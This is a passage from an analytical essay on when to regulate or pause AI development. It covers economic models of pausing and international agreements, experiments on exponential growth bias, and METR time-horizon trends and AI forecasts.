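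Stopping at exactly that point would be hard. Developers and their governments would have to hold AGI back just when it was most valuable to them, and the institutions to make them do so would have to exist already. Hurrying towards AGI leaves less time to build those institutions. The model also has a single decision-maker with no rivals. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

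### A risk ceiling and a deadline at once

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan (not the Joshua Gans of the adoption model) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each stage of development. The deadline limits how many months late a stage can arrive, and it represents the head start over a rival.

Gan's central inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. The example runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group judges that this transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan reads as an irreversible loss of control over AI. It also judges that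 a government cap on risk would reduce that chance to 40%, that there are three leading companies, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up. Most of the other numbers are Gan's own assumptions. For example, he assumes that the available computing power, or compute, doubles every six months.

Danger comes from two sources in the model. State hazard is the danger of operating a model at a given level of capability, so it builds up with each month spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, so it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The monthly hazard is

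(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is the rate at which capability rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both hazards for the current model and for all later ones.

This explains how slowing down can increase the risk. A lab that takes the same steps more slowly faces the same step hazard but spends more months operating each dangerous model. If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on research compute that delays the endpoint by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything, because the lab resumes with four times the compute and moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels. That benefit disappears if a rushed step is sufficiently more dangerous than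 a slow one.

So the case for delay depends mainly on how much safety researchers achieve with the time, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it by treating the cap on risk as a one-year pause and calculating how productive safety research would have to be for that pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. A month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This fitted figure is as uncertain as the judgements behind it.

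He then checks whether both promises can be kept. The scenario's ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of the three companies. Without safety research, the state hazard of the final model alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it 5.8 times. A lab that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17.2 months. It has at most 30 months, 18 of full-speed development plus 12 of permitted delay.

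The 17.2 months of safety work fit well within 30 months, but only if the productivity estimate is roughly right. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2 divided by 30) as productive as the fitted value, no rule can satisfy both promises. At half the fitted value, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months.

Meeting the 57% minimum doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model. Gan therefore constructs a plan that includes both safety research and development. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research. Compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can then follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Each stage of development arrives exactly a year late. The lab can keep both promises with this plan if productivity is at least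 69% of the fitted value. It's an open question whether it can keep them if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, which he compares with 75% at full speed. But the 75% assumes the full fitted productivity, at which the plan leaves only a 2% chance. Under the plan, customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning and a five-year loss of 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the loss to customers.

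The 75% figure is contested, and Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. His 57% and 69% thresholds don't change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 0.049, a less dangerous final model would need fewer halvings and the promises would be easier to keep.

The scenario also shows how little warning accelerating growth can give. At full speed, the hazard starts at about half a percent a month and doesn't exceed the ceiling until month 13. Capability reaches the halfway point after about 15 months, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Someone who waited for the hazard to reach the ceiling would have less than five months left.

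A late pause can even be worse than none. In the simplest version of the model, where the lab resumes the same path after a short pause, a month of pausing changes the total hazard by

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start, this reduces the total of 1.386 by a useful amount, 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. By month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research increases the risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to protect.

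Gan's preference for early pauses depends on lessons from weak models still applying to strong ones. He also tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause, so even in this version pausing at all matters far more than choosing the best month.

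Regulators who adopt a ceiling on risk also accept an uncertain delay. If the productivity of safety research is half the fitted value, slowing the lab's development enough to stay within the scenario's ceiling adds 25 months. At a quarter of the fitted value, it adds 52 months. A rule that fixes how much compute goes to each use makes the dates predictable, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

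### How growing compute weakens an agreement

Rivals appear only as a deadline in that model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models the rival as a second country. Both countries agree to pause, but either could secretly resume. The follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's advances, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

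Compute keeps growing during the pause, even though neither country's models improve. A follower that cheats after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. By then the leader's time to respond has more than halved, although the capability gap is the same. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

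A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperation. In the main example, the cost of the required monitoring reaches that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer hold voluntarily. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, it can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules the agreement out from the start.

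These dates are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to national survival and control. But the shrinking response time requires only that compute keeps growing and that a country that cheats can quickly put that compute to use.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | How people learn | What they cannot undo | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes | Adoption in some sectors | No rival country | Adopt gradually, and more slowly if growth and proportional harm are high |
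| Gans | By using the technology | Varies; reversible adoption strengthens the result | No rival country | Generally adopt faster |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By scaling up and by waiting | Any increase in scale | None; one firm | Cap the rate of increase and adjust it |
| Bostrom | Through safety work and tests, fastest once AGI exists | A failed launch, and deaths during the wait | None; one decision-maker | Often develop quickly, then pause briefly |
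| Gan, one lab | Through safety research of unknown productivity | Loss of control | A fixed deadline | Do safety research first, if it is productive enough |
| Gan, two countries | Through safety research, and inspections for cheating | A secret advance that nobody catches in time | Two countries | Pause together for a limited time |

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans largely about whether people learn about a technology's harms by waiting or only by using it. In the two-period example, allowing first is worth 4 in both cases, while restricting first is worth 8 if people learn by waiting and 2 if they learn only by use, so changing this assumption alone reverses the advice. The best policy may also depend on the type of harm, since people can discover a biased hiring tool's faults by using it but may not discover those of a tool for designing pathogens until someone has released a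 pathogen.

Bostrom wants to pause late and Gan usually wants to pause early, because they disagree about when safety research is most useful. Gan's answer is somewhat closer to Bostrom's in the version of the model where late research is more productive. Bostrom also measures the harm from delay in deaths of people who might have lived for centuries, whereas Gan measures it in lost AI services and never converts them into risk. Better evidence about safety research could narrow the disagreement over timing, but it would not settle how much weight to give people who are not yet alive.

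The models largely leave out the response lag. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can change the cap as soon as evidence arrives, Bostrom's decision-maker can pause on the day AGI becomes available, and in Gan's main example a country can restart development the moment it detects cheating.

A delay in imposing or lifting a restriction can change which choice is better. In the two-period example, allowing the technology first is worth 10 and restricting it first is worth 8 if the government can undo both the harm and the restriction. If imposing a restriction takes a full period, a dangerous technology does harm in both periods, as if the harm were irreversible. Allowing first is then worth only 4, so restricting first is better. But if lifting a restriction also takes a full period, restricting first is worth 0, and allowing first is better again. A slow legislature therefore benefits from an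 early restriction only if the restriction can end quickly, for example because the law expires unless legislators renew it.

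## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

The economic models assume that decision-makers can work out how fast a danger is growing. Psychologists have tested that ability since the 1970s and found that most people greatly underestimate how large a repeatedly multiplying quantity will become. Researchers call this tendency exponential growth bias.

Most of the experiments measure only this bias, in which people misread the curve. People can also respond late if they read the curve correctly but doubt that the growth will continue, or if they believe the forecast and still do nothing.

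### Misreading the curve

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people five years of a growing series and asked them to predict its value five years later. Ninety per cent of the answers were less than half the correct figure. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate the model that fitted these answers. When a quantity grows as *e*^(*bx*), people extrapolate as if it grew as (α*e*^(β*b*))^*x*. Here *b* is the growth rate, β is the share of it that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to write down large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

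One series of this kind runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and reaches 22,026 five years later. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, the model predicts that people will estimate about 403 for that later year. When people see the series as a graph, the model predicts an estimate of 181.

Hamann's *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022) treats the 1975 experiment as a case study of flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the Covid-19 pandemic. But later researchers found the same bias with other designs, so the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on that experiment.

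More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even further. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students series that covered the same range with three, five or seven numbers. Students' extrapolations from seven numbers were about a third as large as those from three. People probably look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together. Someone who follows a technology through every small release may therefore get a weaker sense of its growth than someone who checks it occasionally.

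People judge shrinking series much better than growing ones. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students a series that fell towards zero, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Some of the students had to estimate when the series would reach a given level instead of its future value, and only about a quarter of their answers were more than two years late.

The bias is also linked to real financial decisions. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys in which people estimated the cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments and the interest rate that implied. Households with more biased answers borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter maturities, even after the economists controlled for many other household differences. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these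 households also had lower net worth, but about the same long-term debt relative to income. These are correlations, so something the surveys didn't measure could explain both the bias and the borrowing.

### What doubling times change

People's estimates of exponential growth depend heavily on how the growth is described. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports a March 2020 experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The students estimated how many cases a country with 974 infections would have after 30 days. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Either way, the correct answer was about a million. With the daily rate, 90% of the students guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. With the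 doubling time, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000.

Other students estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days with either description, which was exactly right. When given the doubling time, only 21% overestimated how long it would take.

Schonger and Sele found an even larger error when they asked what protective measures would achieve. Measures that stretched the doubling time from three days to eight would prevent about 984,000 cases in 30 days, but the median guess was 82,000. When participants were asked instead how much time the country would gain before it reached a million cases, the median answer was again right, at 50 days. Advocates might therefore do better to describe the benefit of pacing AI as months gained than as capability avoided.

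In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed 334 online workers from 43 countries three weekly counts of real Covid-19 cases from an unnamed country and asked them to predict the next two. They didn't state a growth rate. In one set, the actual counts for those two weeks averaged 17,450 and 55,934, while the median guesses were 9,500 and 18,000. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the median participant missed 42% of the growth in the first of the two weeks. Participants who saw the counts as plain numbers did better than those who saw a graph.

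To make these results easier to compare, the table gives each as the share of the doublings that a typical participant took into account. The last column shows how long a four-month doubling time would seem to someone who made the same error.

| Experiment | What people saw | Share of doublings counted | A four-month doubling time would seem like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenaar and Sagaria | A graph | 4% | 100 months |
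| Wagenaar and Sagaria | Five numbers | 20% | 20 months |
| Schonger and Sele | A daily growth rate | 39% | 10 months |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Three weekly case counts | 58% | 7 months |
| Schonger and Sele | A doubling time | 80% | 5 months |

The conversions are rough, and the tasks differ in more than presentation. But even the error in the fourth row would have serious consequences, since it made a 24-month law ten months late in the earlier example.

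Charts with a logarithmic scale also help. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves, especially noisy ones. Their errors were smaller on a logarithmic scale and among those who knew more mathematics. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 people 20 graphs each and found that they underestimated growth most on ordinary scales late in an epidemic, when mistakes do the most harm.

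### Doubting that growth will continue

Most of these experiments leave participants no room to doubt the trend. Wagenaar and Timmers told students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", and Schonger and Sele stated the growth rate as a fact. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate misreading, but researchers then can't tell from a low answer whether the person would have believed the trend outside the laboratory.

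Banerjee and colleagues showed participants only past cases, so a low forecast could come from bad extrapolation or from a belief that the outbreak would soon slow. One result may support the second explanation. Participants in countries with fewer than 100 cases missed about 30% of the first week's growth, whereas those in countries with 1,000 or more missed about 57%. If bad extrapolation were the only cause, it's hard to see why living through a larger outbreak would make forecasts worse. Banerjee and colleagues were puzzled too, and speculated about hope, optimism or public messages that the end was near. The countries may also have differed in other ways.

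In AI policy, doubt about whether exponential growth will continue probably matters more than misreading how fast it compounds. Anyone can work out six doublings on a calculator, but that doesn't show whether the sixth will happen. Such doubt is an error only if the growth does continue. Modis argues that every exponential eventually flattens. That may be wrong about AI over the next few years, but accepting it isn't exponential growth bias.

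### Believing the forecast and not acting

The best evidence that correcting the bias changes opinion comes from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), which reports three studies of American online workers in late March 2020. In the first, participants estimated US case numbers for the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

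In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people forget how the spread speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely than those of participants who hadn't read the explanation, and they supported social distancing more. Some of that added support may have come from the news that cases were doubling every three days, which could make anyone more worried.

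The third study fixed this by giving everyone the doubling time. Half the participants estimated cases 15 days ahead in a single jump, and half worked up to it in three-day steps. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 173% higher and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The *p*-values for the differences in support were 0.019 in the second study and 0.024 in the third, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, *p*-values don't measure how much opinion changed. The German research note *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (2021) also reports that a short educational message reduced the bias and raised approval of distancing.

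People can support a measure without acting on it, and the bias seems only weakly linked to behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues asked participants about their hand-washing, mask-wearing and other precautions. People with more bias reported being slightly less cautious, but the bias alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation between people. The behaviour was self-reported, and Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that the bias caused it.

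People can also support a measure without understanding exponential growth. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* (2020), a survey of students in Germany, 39% strongly underestimated exponential growth, yet large majorities disapproved of most of the rule-breaking described to them. They may have trusted experts or followed the people around them. If so, a government could win support for an early AI measure without first explaining exponential growth to the public.

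None of these studies tested whether people who made a correct forecast then failed to act on it. That failure might be the most important one for governments and companies.

### From volunteers to officials

The participants were mostly students and online workers who answered alone, quickly and for very little money. Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds for each problem, Banerjee and colleagues paid at most a dollar, and Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators. None of these experiments was about AI. The results may not carry over to government ministers, who have months to decide, a staff and usually somebody who can run a model.

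Help of that kind should remove arithmetic mistakes, but it probably won't remove the whole bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) separate arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones. Someone who doesn't see that a problem involves compounding won't enter the right calculation. Their participants also greatly overestimated their own accuracy. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) found that people were overconfident even about solving such problems with a spreadsheet, and concluded that biased people seek too little help.

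Stango and Zinman, however, found that more biased households used financial advice more and gained more from it. Both results can be true, since a household may take more advice than its neighbours and still less than it needs. A forecast can help officials only if they ask for it and believe it when it looks absurd. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. Among Schonger and Sele's students who had to estimate case numbers, more than 80% believed that other people's answers were too low, yet most had guessed too low themselves.

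The experiments don't include competitors. A company that forecasts AI progress perfectly may still decline to slow down because it expects a competitor to overtake it. To outsiders, this can look the same as misjudging exponential growth, but better charts wouldn't change the company's decision.

### Growth that is about to level off

Teaching people to extrapolate properly could make them overreact when a trend is about to flatten. Banerjee and colleagues' data give some support to this worry. In the early US data, the second of the two weekly increases was about ten times the first, but the median participant expected it to be about three times the first. In the later German data, the second increase was only about twice the first, which is what the median participant expected. People seem to assume modest acceleration almost regardless of the data they see, so their predictions are much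 too low when growth is explosive but fairly accurate when it is slowing.

Some aids that reduce underestimation can also cause overestimation. In the graph experiment *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), participants underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. When Schonger and Sele described slower growth, with cases doubling every eight days, the median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer was 13,105. That overestimate is small compared with the underestimates at the faster rate.

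The more serious risk is that people calculate exponential growth correctly, but the trend stops. Lammers and colleagues put US infections at 200,000 by the end of March 2020. Doubling every three days would have produced 6.4 million by mid-April, but growth slowed, and the confirmed count stayed far below that. A participant who had learned to calculate exponential growth perfectly would have forecast far too many cases. That mistake may have been useful, since the distancing it encouraged could slow the spread. The same mistake about a technology that is about to reach its natural limit would produce a false alarm.

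## What AI trends and forecasts have shown about timing

To judge whether AI is about to reach such a limit, a government needs measurements of AI itself rather than psychology experiments. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. They show rapid growth, but the date they imply for a given level of capability can shift by years depending on methodological choices that have no obviously right answer.

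### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. In its simplest form, the curve is

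chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tests of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

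The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a figure posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If a danger requires a model that succeeds 80% of the time instead of half the time, it arrives about two and a half doublings later, which is ten months if the horizon doubles every four months.

### Three doubling times from one update

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 29 January 2026, it published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, using 228 tasks instead of 170. METR (2026) reported a different doubling time for each starting year.

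The table shows what each would mean for a hundredfold increase over the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR estimated that horizon at 320 minutes, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to 533 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. The last column gives the latest date to start work on a law that takes 24 months.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold increase | Date reached | Start the law by |
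|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 43 months | June 2029 | June 2027 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 29 months | April 2028 | April 2026 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 19 months | July 2027 | July 2025 |

The starting dates in the table are almost two years apart, about as long as the law takes. Legislators should have started four months before Claude Opus 4.5 came out if the fastest trend is right, but could wait until the middle of 2027 if the slowest is.

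A trend fitted only to the latest period better reflects a recent change of pace, but it relies on fewer models, so one unusual result can shift it. Even with the starting year fixed at 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which moves the projected date of the hundredfold increase by a year.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and relied on estimates for the others.

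On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical adjustment that restrains the fitted curves. The January figures predate that fix. A correction that cut a model's horizon by a fifth would move the expected date by only a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed that easier range during 2023 and 2024, which may partly explain the fast doubling times but doesn't seem to explain them entirely. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet,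 which had a 60-minute horizon in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 nine months later, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

### The same growth as a straight line

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

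Progress looks steady on a chart of the index but explosive on a linear chart of time horizons for the same years, because the index works much like a logarithmic scale. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months when the index rises 14 points a year. A government that took comfort from the index's straight line would be reading a roughly logarithmic scale as a linear one.

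Neither scale marks the point where danger begins. Amodei changed his mind about regulation mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities, which he could not have learned about from any index score.

### When models outgrow the tests

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The tests had too few tasks that the newest models could not do.

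Other tests have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. The report proposes that governments rethink their assumptions once AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, five times METR's limit. At a four-month doubling time, models would take about nine months to get from that limit to 80-hour projects, and during that time METR's chart could not reliably show how close they were.

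Better tests can close such a gap, but they take time to build. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. It describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful.

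### A change of pace that outsiders could not see

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. From August to October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research there. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

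Such a change would leave much less time to respond. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, with five points per doubling, a hundredfold increase in the time horizon takes 28 months. At 1.9 times that rate it takes 15 months, with a range of 10 to 19 months across METR's interval. In this illustration, a law that takes two years to prepare would be ready four months before the hundredfold increase at the slower rate, but nine months after it at the faster one.

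The cause of the speed-up is uncertain. METR attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, but with many reservations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two: the index favours easily checked tasks, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

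Outsiders can't determine how the pace of AI progress has changed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The newest models in the analysis were also unreleased. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models made that reading hard to sustain. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fit well.

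A regulator who watched only released models would therefore have noticed the change months after Anthropic could have. Those months add to the detection delay and the response lag.

### Benchmarks and real work

Most of these tests use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use the models. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he adjusted the figure for vague instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark trends implied tasks 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

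If the gap stays the same size, it delays the arrival of a given capability without changing the doubling time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. With that delay, a law that would otherwise come far too late would arrive almost on time, but no earlier. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026.

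OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough check. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. On a curve like METR's fitted to those four numbers, the 50% horizon (the length of task that the agents complete half the time) rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. So Naam may well be right that reliable performance is improving slowly, even though the 50% horizon is growing almost as fast as on the benchmarks.

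The fit is crude because none of the four success rates is close to 80%. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company that wants AI to run its research needs reliable results, because people have to find and repair the failures. An attacker can try again after a failure, and at a 13% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is lower, because real attempts aren't fully independent and GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks. Still, slow progress in reliability is much more reassuring about automated research than about cyberattacks.

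High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

### Forecasts that were too low

Nobody can yet say how good forecasters are at predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check them against. (They also disclose that language models did most of the drafting of their report, with human researchers directing and checking.)

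Forecasts of AI progress are unstable. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A legislature could justify very different start dates for safety rules depending on which survey question it used.

Narrower forecasts are easier to check, and many have been too cautious. In early 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The piece noted that this estimate was very uncertain, but if it was right, a single new model covered half the expected distance in under three months. Researchers close to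 the subject also misjudged the speed-up at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Solar power has a longer record. The International Energy Agency's annual outlooks repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces A. E. Hoekstra's chart of these misses and a similar one of United Nations projections, which repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off. The agency calls its outlooks scenarios rather than forecasts, but anyone who used them to plan for growth in solar power would have planned for too little.

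### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that may have overestimated the pace of AI progress. When GPT-5 came out that August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the scenario's fastest curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. Another pointed out that AI was at 75% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, while the scenario had AI reaching 85% by the end of the month.

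On METR's chart, however, Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks since August 2025, so the comparison is loose, but the curve that looked refuted that month may have been only a few months early. Using company records, Naam finds that the same scenario overestimated real-world task lengths more than 100-fold. thezvi interprets METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI's contribution to research is several months ahead of the scenario. People can therefore judge the forecast nearly right, far too high or slightly too low, depending on what they think it predicted.

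Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that even most people who worry about such extreme risks expect them to be a few years away.

In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Trends can also stop, as processor clock speeds almost did in the mid-2000s after climbing for decades. Chips still kept doing more calculations per second because designers made them work in parallel. A forecaster would therefore have done well by extrapolating total computing power, but badly by extrapolating clock speed.

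### Will growth level off in time?

Some critics think AI's growth will soon flatten too, since every exponential eventually does, as Modis argues. Astral Codex Ten replies that exponentials do always flatten, but that knowing this is almost useless because it doesn't show when the flattening will start.

Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argued in a paper that METR's time horizons were following an S-curve and would soon flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and the measured horizons kept rising. Astral Codex Ten and *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, both use what seems to be this paper as a cautionary example, and *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* treats it as debunked.

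The new models count heavily against that particular curve, but they don't show that growth will continue for the three years or so that a slow law might take. The rest of the evidence is also selective, since Astral Codex Ten's "Hall Of Fame" contains only people who expected a bend too soon. A list of people who expected one too late could include anyone who extrapolated the airspeed record, which the same essay says has stuck at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody in this debate has counted how often each mistake happens.

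Fitting a better curve won't help much. METR rejects S-curves for its data because growth shows no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Modis's calculation implied the same problem for legislators. The problem also makes confident extrapolation hard to justify, because a good exponential fit doesn't show whether there is a ceiling further up.

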